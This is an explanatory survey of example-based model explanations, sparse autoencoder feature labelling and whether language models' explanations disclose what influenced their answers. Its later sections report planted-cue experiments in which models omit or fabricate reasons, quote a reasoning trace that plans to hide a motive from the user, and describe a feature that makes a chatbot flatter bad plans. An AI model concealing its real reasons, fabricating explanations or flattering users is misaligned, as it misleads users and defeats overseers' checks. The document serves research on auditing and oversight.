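The researchers regard this as an improvement. For example, the classifier had called an ambiguous picture of a pie decorated with lemons "lemon", and the box made that answer understandable. The effect is less welcome for someone looking for errors, because the highlights made wrong labels seem more correct. But the difference was small, came from an unplanned analysis, and was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.036).

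### Language models as stand-ins for participants

The latest retest of these findings used AI models in place of people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 multimodal language models pretend to be study participants in reconstructed versions of the income and biography tasks. Each model answered 416 cases per task with no AI advice, with advice and feature scores, and with advice and two labelled neighbours.

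In the income task, the human participants had done best with examples, second best without help, and worst with feature scores. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order, and the orders of the other ten correlated positively with it. For six models, though, the uncertainty was too large to rule out no agreement or even the reverse order. The biography task was uninformative because the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference.

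The retest only weakly supports the original result. With only three conditions, half of all possible orders correlate positively with the human one, and models with similar training don't provide independent evidence. The models may also have responded to the AI's mistakes on the neighbours, as people did, so the retest can't show whether they compared the cases. Its designers recommend such tests to complement experiments with people, and a larger repetition with human participants would be more informative.

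### Two gulls over the sea

An example doesn't come with a rule, so readers have to infer one. Poché and colleagues describe a person who sees two red, round objects and thinks the model matched them by colour, when it used shape. Researchers who label a model's internal features by reading example texts face the same uncertainty. The problem is worse for someone checking a model, because the first rule they think of is usually the one the model was meant to use.

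Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a gull flying over the sea "gull", and the software shows the photograph's two nearest neighbours in the training data, which are also gulls over the sea. A classifier that detects only water would give much the same neighbours if almost all the gulls in the training data are over the sea and almost everything over the sea is a gull. So a reader who sees white feathers and hooked bills in all three pictures may be wrong to conclude that the classifier recognises gulls.

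| Photograph | Label if the classifier uses the bird | Label if it uses the sea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gull over the sea | Gull | Gull |
| Its two neighbours, gulls over the sea | Gull | Gull |
| A gull in a car park | Gull | Something else |
| A crow over the sea | Crow | Gull |

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the classifier uses the bird, and the only alternative is that it uses the sea. The neighbours are about equally likely either way, so the reader should stay 90% sure, however similar the neighbours look. Ten more gulls over the sea wouldn't change that. The reader then learns that the classifier called the crow a gull. If this mistake has a 5% chance when the classifier uses the bird and an 80% chance when it uses the sea, the odds in favour of the bird fall from 9:1 to (9 × 0.05):(1 × 0.8), or 0.45:0.8. The reader should now be only 36% sure that the classifier uses the bird.

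MMD-critic could find the gull in the car park. The typical gull in this dataset is over the sea, so the prototypes would be too, and the gull in the car park would stand out like the applicant who owed 14,000 euros. This would only work if the similarity score took account of the background, and even then the method might instead pick pictures that are unusual for uninteresting reasons, such as blur. The reader would also need to see how the classifier labelled the gull.

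The crow is a mismatched neighbour, meaning one whose true label differs from the classifier's answer. If the classifier uses the sea, its internal numbers for the crow will be close to those for the gull, and the software may retrieve the crow without a special search. A reader who sees only the picture may take it for a dark gull, so the explanation has to include the true label. In a real case from Kenny, Delaney and Keane, a classifier labelled a zebra a "fence". Their software traced the mistake to blue backgrounds and grassy fields that the photograph shared with training pictures of fences. In that case, the label was so obviously wrong that nobody would have thought the classifier was using the intended rule.

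The software can also search for the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case with a different outcome. In the loan example, the woman's nearest neighbour in the model's numbers, Applicant B, did not get a loan either, which makes her refusal look routine. Her nearest unlike neighbour is Applicant A, who has the same income, owes 1,000 euros more and got the loan, so only the district could have counted against her.

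*Cases Are King*, a user study of how to present similar cases as explanations, found that people rated an explanation as less good, less convincing and less trustworthy when it showed the nearest unlike neighbour (the closest case with a different outcome) as well as the most similar case. A bank that chose its explanations by customers' ratings would probably leave out the unlike neighbour.

Another approach is to vary the examples on purpose. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) does this for models that rate how similar two things are. If a model rates two patients as similar, the paper's software searches for several other pairs with about the same rating, giving priority to pairs that differ from one another. When the pairs share diseases but come from different social backgrounds, a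 reader can rule out social background as the reason for the rating. For the gull, this would mean choosing neighbours with different backgrounds, and failing to find any would be a reason for suspicion.

All these methods need a suitable case in the data. No neighbour, prototype or criticism from the wolf and husky photographs could have separated the wolf from the snow, because the two always appeared together. Somebody would have needed a new or altered photograph. For classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored prototypes, Poché and colleagues describe a method that changes one property of the image at a time, such as its hue or the shapes in it, and measures how much the similarity score drops.

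## Describing a model's internal features from example texts

Examples can explain single predictions or whole datasets. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, also use them to describe one part of the network. They collect the texts to which that part responds most strongly and look for what the texts have in common. The resulting description is supposed to hold for every text the model might process, but it is based on only a few.

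### Neurons and the interpretability illusion

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers. Researchers call each position in a list a neuron, and the number at that position its activation. The language model BERT ends with 768 of these numbers for each sentence. To learn what a neuron stands for, researchers run a large set of sentences through the model and read the ones with the highest activations. For a dataset S, the top sentence is

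argmax ⟨x, v⟩ over all x in S

where x is the list of numbers for a sentence and v is the direction under study. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. For a single neuron, v is 1 at that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, so the result is simply the neuron's activation. Researchers usually read the top ten sentences or so.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in several datasets. The top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. In those from novels, people pulled documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated,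 which Bolukbasi and colleagues called an interpretability illusion.

Two annotators read the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, mixed with 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, without knowing which kind of set they were reading. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets, although nobody would expect a random direction to represent anything. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

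The cause is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and share a topic. The four datasets also occupied separate regions, so changing the dataset changed which group of sentences was furthest along a direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended checking any interpretation on several datasets.

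### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the model's list of numbers, x, as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

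Researchers call each learned direction d, together with its strength z, a feature. Here the word means something inside the model, not an input like the income and debts used by the loan models. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers inside the language model Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 features. Typically, less than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active at once. One feature might respond to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another to misspelled words.

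Training minimises a loss, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give in its standard form as the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. If λ is 0.1, two features with strengths 3 and 1 and an error of 0.5 give a loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.9. Six features with a total strength of 9 and an error of 0.1 give a loss of 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.0, so training favours the two-feature solution. Some newer designs instead limit how many features can be active.

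A trained autoencoder provides thousands of numbered features, but someone still has to work out what each one responds to, because the training loss does not refer to meaning.

### Writing and scoring a label

Because models have so many features, researchers use language models to describe them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text through the model being studied and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show another language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what the excerpts share. They estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

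The label then has to predict activations on other texts. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model reads the label and 100 new texts, 50 of which activate the feature, and says which ones they are. The score is

(h + r) / 100

where h is the number of activating texts it picks out and r is the number of other texts it correctly rejects. Guessing would give about 0.5.

This is called a detection score. In simulation, an older method, a language model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In fuzzing, the model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. A label can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection if it names the right words but misses the contexts in which they activate the feature, so Paulo and colleagues recommend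 using more than one score. When people rated 81 labels against real texts, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with their ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Top texts or the whole range

The label depends on which 40 excerpts the language model is given. The texts that activate a feature most strongly often share a clear theme that texts with weaker activations lack. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose top texts are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to be about international conflict in general. Another feature's top texts are about the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker ones mention spacecraft.

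Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing the excerpts used to write labels for more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 texts that didn't activate the feature and 100 that did, taking ten of the activating texts from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. Labels written from the most strongly activating texts were concise and specific, and they were better at rejecting texts that didn't activate the feature than labels written from texts sampled across the range. But they lost more accuracy on weak activations and scored lower on average. Sampling across the range sometimes produced labels too vague to mean much.

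Suppose a feature in a chatbot activates on 1,000 texts out of 10 million. Sorted by strength, they look like this:

| Activation | Texts | Glowing restaurant reviews | Users excited about a plan | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest quarter | 250 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Second quarter | 250 | 75 | 150 | 25 |
| Third quarter | 250 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| Weakest quarter | 250 | 5 | 210 | 35 |
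| All | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 100 |

The ten texts that activate the feature most strongly are all restaurant reviews, so a language model shown only those labels the feature "glowing restaurant reviews". This label fits all ten examples but only 30% of the texts that activate the feature. If the researchers instead draw five texts from each quarter of the ranking, they can expect about six restaurant reviews, twelve texts from excited users and two others. The label might then be "people expressing enthusiasm", which fits 900 of the 1,000 texts. But suppose it also fits a fifth of the texts that don't activate the feature.

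Which label scores better depends on the test. Assume that the 50 strongest texts are all restaurant reviews, that the narrow label fits none of the inactive texts in the test, and that the scoring model applies both labels perfectly:

| Label | Tested on the 50 strongest texts | Tested across the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glowing restaurant reviews | (50 + 50)/100 = 100% | (15 + 50)/100 = 65% |
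| People expressing enthusiasm | (50 + 40)/100 = 90% | (45 + 40)/100 = 85% |

A researcher who uses top texts both to write and to test labels will choose the narrow label and never see it fail. Paulo and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for this reason. The broad label's 85% also overstates how well it works, because half the test texts activate the feature, while almost no real texts do. Among the 10 million texts, "people expressing enthusiasm" would fit about 2 million, and only 900 of those activate the feature.

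### A bias that the strongest images hid

An earlier experiment with images showed how much the middle of the activation range can reveal. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a classifier to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position alone was enough to identify the shape.

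The six images that most strongly activated the output for "square" were all large squares, and their positions showed no sign of the bias. The researchers then looked at six images whose scores for "square" were close to zero. Three of these weren't squares but were on the left. A large square evidently scored highly wherever it was, so the effect of position was visible only when the shape alone didn't produce a clear score.

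The researchers had planted this bias, so they knew what to look for, and six images is a small sample. They got stronger evidence from real photographs. Only 1% of the photographs used to train a blond-hair classifier showed blond men. When the researchers grouped the photographs with middling scores, one group consisted of blond people with features such as short hair and a masculine jaw. They retrained the classifier's last layer on photographs from the middle of the score range. Its accuracy on the group it handled worst rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while its average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%.

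The outputs in this experiment had known meanings, unlike autoencoder features. But some researchers who label features also sample from the whole range of activations, a practice that Paulo and colleagues took from work published in 2023. *DECODE*, for instance, uses 20 examples per feature, five from each of four bands of activation strength.

### What a good label score certifies

Label scores are repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder five times with different random choices. The average was 0.839, and a gap of about 0.016 between two single runs would be enough to indicate a real difference. But the score could not reliably separate similar autoencoders, because differences between training runs obscured the differences between designs. Chanin also tested other measures on artificial data with known features, but could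 not test label scores this way because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

A high label score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. In one common design, these autoencoders got an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. The restricted directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so they weren't purely random, but the result resembles the finding in BERT that the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for real neurons. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they rebuilt the data fairly well.

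People who read the examples catch some failures that scores miss. In the *DECODE* study, three experts each sorted about 90 features by hand, with the help of labels from three language models, and software extended their judgements to all 16,384 features. By this count, 45–51% of the features were well explained. That figure is rough, because the extended judgements agreed much less well than the experts' own with a reference set, which one of the researchers had compiled with a language model's help. A rule that relied on automatic measures classed 58% of the noisy features, whose texts had no coherent pattern, as well explained. It classed only 10% of them as noisy, compared with 67–87% in the experts' results.

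One expert also compared two features. One responded to "state", and the other to words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", apparently everything beginning with "sta" except "state". Each label was accurate on its own, but only the comparison showed how arbitrary the boundary between them was. Another expert read the automatic labels before the examples and later had to reverse three judgements. Kim and colleagues conclude that people should look at the evidence first.

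A feature can also fail to activate on texts that its label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. One known cause is that a feature for mathematics may not activate when a more specific feature for algebra activates instead. Only about a fifth of the sampled features passed the filters for this test, which excluded rare features, so the overall share of features with this problem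 is unknown.

### Testing many features at once

Someone who searches thousands of features for a link to some behaviour will find many by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical method for limiting such false discoveries. It gives every feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the behaviour. A model then predicts the behaviour from the features and knockoffs together, and each feature gets the statistic

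W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones lie above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in the small language model Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, so at most 11 could have fallen below the negative threshold, since 12/129 is about 0.093 and 13/129 is just over 0.1.

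The remaining 75% need not be noise or spurious correlation, although Enkhbayar describes them that way. A real feature for legal language could be unrelated to whether a reviewer liked a film. The 10% limit also uses a normal distribution to approximate how the features actually vary. The method tests whether a feature is related to a task, so it doesn't check whether the feature's label is correct.

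### Massive activations

Choosing features by their importance to the model introduces a different distortion. In many language models, a few activations are enormous and depend little on the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these activations can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different combination.

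One study ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when each one was removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A researcher who labelled only the most important features would mostly be describing features that a second run would not reproduce.

The correction is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. Delisle and Tan then had one language model label the 100 most important features and another score the labels. Their score is the chance that the scoring model ranks a text that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so 0.5 means guessing. On Pythia-1.4B, the score rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with the correction, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two language models swapped roles. Before the correction, the swap alone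 raised the score by 0.118, so the score evidently depends partly on which model writes the labels and which scores them.

Scores also improved on GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so the correction does not reliably fix bad labels. The problem it addresses is smaller in the Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variation, and in autoencoders whose developers normalised the activations beforehand.

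### When the label hides unwanted behaviour

Suppose the chatbot's developers want it to give honest advice, but the feature makes it praise users' plans, including bad ones. An auditor searching the labels for signs of flattery would skip "glowing restaurant reviews", even though twice as many of the activating texts come from users excited about a plan as from restaurant reviews. The label fits every example the auditor would see but leaves out the contexts that matter for this audit.

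Sampling across the range would expose the problem here because those contexts are common, but it is much less likely to reveal rare ones. If only 1% of the activating texts involve the unwanted behaviour, 20 randomly drawn texts have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of including at least one of them. A feature may also fail to activate when what it seems to detect is present. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to detect harmful requests. If it responds to only some of them, an auditor who relies on it will miss the rest.

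Even a label that predicts every activation describes only what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it and its detection score was only 0.6. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe by their effects than features with high scores, so an auditor who discards badly labelled features may discard some whose effects are easy to describe.

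Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that a feature's activations on ordinary texts don't in general determine the effect of changing it. In one example, which they chose afterwards to illustrate this, Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one ranked 23rd changed the model's internal numbers much less, but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. A weak activation can therefore matter more than a strong one, which is another reason not to judge a feature by its top texts.

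Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions based on activations gave the right direction of change for only 17–35% of the single-feature removals that had any effect. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small internal changes, were right for 91–97%. The auditor could therefore start from the behaviour instead of the labels, by collecting messages that describe bad plans, using gradients to find the features that most affect the chatbot's replies, and switching those features off to see whether the praise stops. Guo and colleagues found that features chosen by gradients had larger average effects on new prompts than features chosen by how closely their activations tracked the output.

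## What language models include and omit when they explain themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers in ordinary sentences, so the reader does not have to interpret scores or examples. Language models learn from text written by people, so their explanations may share human habits. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, looked for such habits in answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.

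### Human habits in GPT-4's explanations

Kunz and Kuhlmann chose properties of human explanations that critics consider unsuitable for explaining a model:

- Selectivity: for example, explaining why eating less beef helps the climate by mentioning methane from cattle but not deforestation.
- Illustrative elements: adding something that helps the listener but may have played no part in reaching the answer, such as cutting a pizza into 12 slices to show that 12 divided by 4 is 3.
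- Subjectivity: relying on personal opinion, as when someone recommends Lisbon for its food.
- Misleading explanations: arguing for an answer that is wrong.

They regard selectivity as one kind of incompleteness. Another kind is leaving common knowledge for the listener to fill in, which they did not count because raters in a preliminary study often disagreed about whether it was present.

The answers came from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions that a language model wrote and GPT-4 answered. The researchers picked 200 instructions that seemed to call for an explanation and skipped others, such as requests for poetry. Three raters then answered yes/no questions about each answer. The table counts the answers for which at least two raters said yes:

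| Type of request | Requests | Explained | Selective | Illustrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists and facts | 92 | 80 | 64 | 63 |
| Text classification | 29 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Code | 27 | 17 | 3 | 10 |
| Maths | 26 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Grammar and language | 19 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| All, including others | 200 | 137 | 79 | 86 |

The totals in the paper's text, 61 selective and 58 illustrated explanations, differ from those in its table, but the counts by type of request fit the table. By either set of totals, selective and illustrated explanations each made up roughly 40–65% of all the explanations. Selectivity was common for questions about complicated subjects such as nutrition and rare in maths and code, where an explanation can often give every step.

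The selectivity figure shows little about what GPT-4 left out. Raters judged whether the explanation listed contributing factors, so the figure measures the form of the explanations. Raters could not know which factors had influenced the answer, or whether an important one was missing.

Raters found almost no misleading explanations, probably because of the dataset. A language model had written its instructions, so they were likely to be familiar and easy. Kunz and Kuhlmann gave a model a less familiar sum, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, and it answered 0.8117. It explained that the fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117. The fractions actually add up to about 0.2017, so the right answer is about 0.7417. The explanation also gets its own addition wrong, since 0.7117 + 0.54 is 1.2517.

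Whether these habits are useful depends on the reader. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test this on users, but they argued that the benefits and harms would fall as follows:

| Reader | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor of the model's decisions | A short, illustrated account is easy to compare with their own beliefs | The model looks unbiased if the explanation omits a biased factor |
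| Everyday user | Familiar kinds of explanation raise trust, justified or not | A convincing argument for a wrong answer can lead to a harmful decision |
| Developer fixing faults | Explanations of wrong answers can reveal a flaw | The stated reasons may have little to do with the model's decision |
| Student | Simplification makes new material easier | The student can't tell when the explanation is wrong |
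| Scientist looking for new ideas | Even a wrong explanation may suggest a connection | The explanation can still mislead, although an expert can judge it |

Later experiments fill the gap in the selectivity figure by deliberately introducing a cause, so the experimenters know of at least one influence that a full explanation should mention.

### Planting a cue

The experiment takes four steps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give a case that shows how it works:

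1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. In this case, the question was about Pope Urban II's interest in Jerusalem, and the model correctly chose the option about pilgrimages.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours a wrong option. Here, the added text claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the option about trade routes.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the option in the cue, as it did here.
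4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue as a reason.

The third step matters because an explanation can properly leave out a cue that had no effect on the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) followed this procedure with 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and again with each of several cues. When the answer changed, Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning openly relied on the cue.

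| Cue | Answers changed, out of 5,976 | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently better.

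These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. A second method, which searched for keywords before consulting three other language models, gave an overall figure of 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, whereas the earlier study that introduced these kinds of cue found 39%. Young thinks the more explicit wording of the new cues explains part of the difference.

Some answers may also have changed for unrelated reasons, because each model answered each version of a question only once. Another test added no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 answers changed to that option. If that many of the 650 changes in the last row were unrelated to the cue, the cue had no influence to report in more than a quarter of those explanations.

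### Two percentages that measure different things

A larger gap appears in Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, which tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned a planted hint without prompting in 20.7% of trials, and confirmed that they had noticed it in 99.4% when asked. Mehta concludes that models notice hints and deliberately leave them out. But the two figures do not measure the same thing:

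| | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprompted mention | First responses that contain a listed keyword or part of the hint, whether or not the model followed the hint | 394 of 1,908 |
| Acknowledgement when asked | Replies that confirm noticing a hint | 1,896 of 1,908 |

The first figure includes every trial in which the model ignored the hint. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, so a model that answered correctly had no need to discuss them. In Mehta's main experiment, 3,008 responses did not mention the hint, counting both the ordinary trials and those in which the prompt warned that someone was monitoring the reasoning. Of these, 2,101 gave the correct answer, and only 382 gave the wrong answer that the hint had suggested. Some of those 382 may have been ordinary mistakes, because Mehta did not ask the same questions without the hint first.

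The second figure comes from a leading follow-up question, which asked whether the model had noticed "any hints, suggested answers, or metadata in the question". A yes may only mean that the model could find the hint once asked about hints. Mehta acknowledges that the follow-up may have raised the rate.

In a related test, instructions to look for hints before answering led models to report a hint in 150 of 220 trials that contained none. In another test, the same instruction increased how often models followed misleading hints, from 29.5% of trials to 53.2%.

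Mehta's counts are also inconsistent. They include 317 responses in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it and later denied noticing it, but the acknowledgement rates in the two relevant sets of trials allow only about 33 denials. The 99% figure is therefore poor evidence of concealment, and the 21% figure can't be read as the share of influences that models disclose.

### Asking about a missing answer

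Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three open models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Each request had one item that almost always appeared in the answer, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then inserted an instruction to leave this item out into the model's own reasoning, and let the model continue from there.

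The planted reason was either plausible or extreme. The plausible one for Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked why the item was missing. Another language model sorted the replies into three groups:

- Disclosure: the reply gives the planted reason as the model's own reason.
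- Fabrication: the reply gives some other specific reason, for instance that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century.
- Evasion: the reply gives no clear reason, for instance that there are many great scientists to choose from.

On a sample of 500 replies, this sorting matched the majority view of three human annotators 93.6% of the time.

| Model | Item still in list, plausible reason | Item still in list, extreme reason | Disclosure, plausible reason | Disclosure, extreme reason |
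| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

All the other replies were fabrications or evasions, and Hao and colleagues describe fabrications from all three models.

The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers report asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained the item. If so, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed a plausible reason for up to 63% of the lists that left the item out. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons to only about 7%.

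The set-up may also have encouraged concealment. In the published examples, the instructions told the model that the user could not see its reasoning. In one, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the hostile motive in its reasoning, ruled out revealing it and planned a more respectable answer, adding that "the user must never know". The planted text had already described the omission as the model's own decision, so the experiment shows that a model can continue a pattern of concealment but doesn't measure how often a model would start one itself.

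### Brevity or concealment

An explanation that omits a cue may simply be brief. Grice's maxim of quantity implies that a speaker need not repeat what the listener has just said, and a user who included a professor's opinion in the prompt already knows about it.

This objection is strong against Mehta's 21% figure, because an explanation of a correct answer doesn't need to mention a bad hint. It is weaker where the cue changed the answer, because the cue is then part of what the user wants to know. It hardly applies to fabrications, which add a false reason. But even a fabrication doesn't prove concealment, because the model may have no reliable information about what influenced it and produce a plausible reason instead.

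An experiment could separate brevity from concealment by varying the cue and the question:

| Variation | Expected if the model is being brief | Expected if it conceals awkward reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare harmless and awkward cues that change equally many answers | It mentions both equally often | It mentions the awkward cue less often |
| Ask for every influence, at any length | It mentions both cues more often | Mainly the harmless cue appears more often |
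| Ask specifically about the changed answer | It names the cue | It gives another reason |

The last two variations also need trials without a cue, to show how often the question alone produces a false report.

Hao and colleagues' results include a comparison of the first kind. Qwen3-235B left out the item about equally often whether the reason was plausible or extreme, but it disclosed the plausible reason in 70.9% of its replies and the extreme one in only 17.9%. Either reason would fit in a sentence, so a preference for short answers does not explain the difference. However, the extreme reason was bizarre as well as awkward, so a better comparison would use reasons that sound equally natural.

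Young's results suggest the opposite. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained without permission more often than a professor's opinion, even though the key is more awkward to cite. The answer-key cue also explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have raised the acknowledgement rate. Young examined the reasoning before the answer, while Hao and colleagues examined replies to a user, and models may conceal more in text they address to someone.

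A different kind of test asks whether the written reasoning contains enough information to account for the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call reasoning complete if the prompt adds nothing more about the answer once the reasoning is known. They run the model normally, then block the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, and compare the probabilities:

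D = Σ p(a | P, C) · ln[ p(a | P, C) / p(a | C) ]

P is the prompt, C is the written reasoning, and the sum runs over the possible answers a. Suppose a cue in the prompt favours option B, and the model normally gives B a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.2 when the model can use only its written reasoning, then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, so something in the prompt affected the answer without passing through the reasoning. If the probability falls only to 0.85, D is about 0.01, and the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the answer.

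A low D does not guarantee that the reasoning includes the cue. If a professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for B without mentioning the professor, the argument alone is enough to produce B, so D stays low. The planted-cue experiment would detect this case, because the argument appears only when the cue is present. D also can't show whether a gap in the reasoning comes from brevity or concealment.

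Jia and colleagues also found D unreliable when a model is nearly certain of its answer. They prefer a measure based on gradients, which estimates how much of the answer's sensitivity comes from the prompt. It correctly ranked two models by how often their reasoning acknowledged hints, but with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

An omission is equally harmful to someone checking a model whatever its cause, but the remedy differs. Asking for a longer explanation can recover reasons left out for brevity, but it may only produce additional false reasons if the model conceals awkward ones or has no access to its reasons.

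### From internal computation to the user's screen

Young also searched the reasoning texts and final answers for words related to the cue. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers. Keyword searches are rough, and a final answer may be too short to give any reasons. Still, a person who reads only the answer will usually miss the cue even when the reasoning mentions it.

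Li and colleagues divide what an observer might see into four access tiers. The last column follows an invented version of the question about Pope Urban II:

| Tier | What the observer gets | What it might show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Internal computation | The numbers inside the model and their effects | The professor's opinion raises the score of "trade routes" |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | Everything the model writes before its answer | "Pilgrimages fits best. But the professor chose trade routes, so I'll go with that." |
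| III. Processed reasoning trace | A summary or filtered version | "Compared the options and considered expert opinion." |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or report | "The speech encouraged Europeans to rebuild trade routes." |

Each step can remove information or add distortions. A summary may drop the model's hesitation and change of mind, which makes the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may be shaped more by clarity, company policy or persuasion than by accuracy. In the example, the summary mentions an expert, so a reader could ask which one, but the final explanation gives no hint that there was one. Li and colleagues have not tested this part of their argument, since their experiments cover only the first two tiers.

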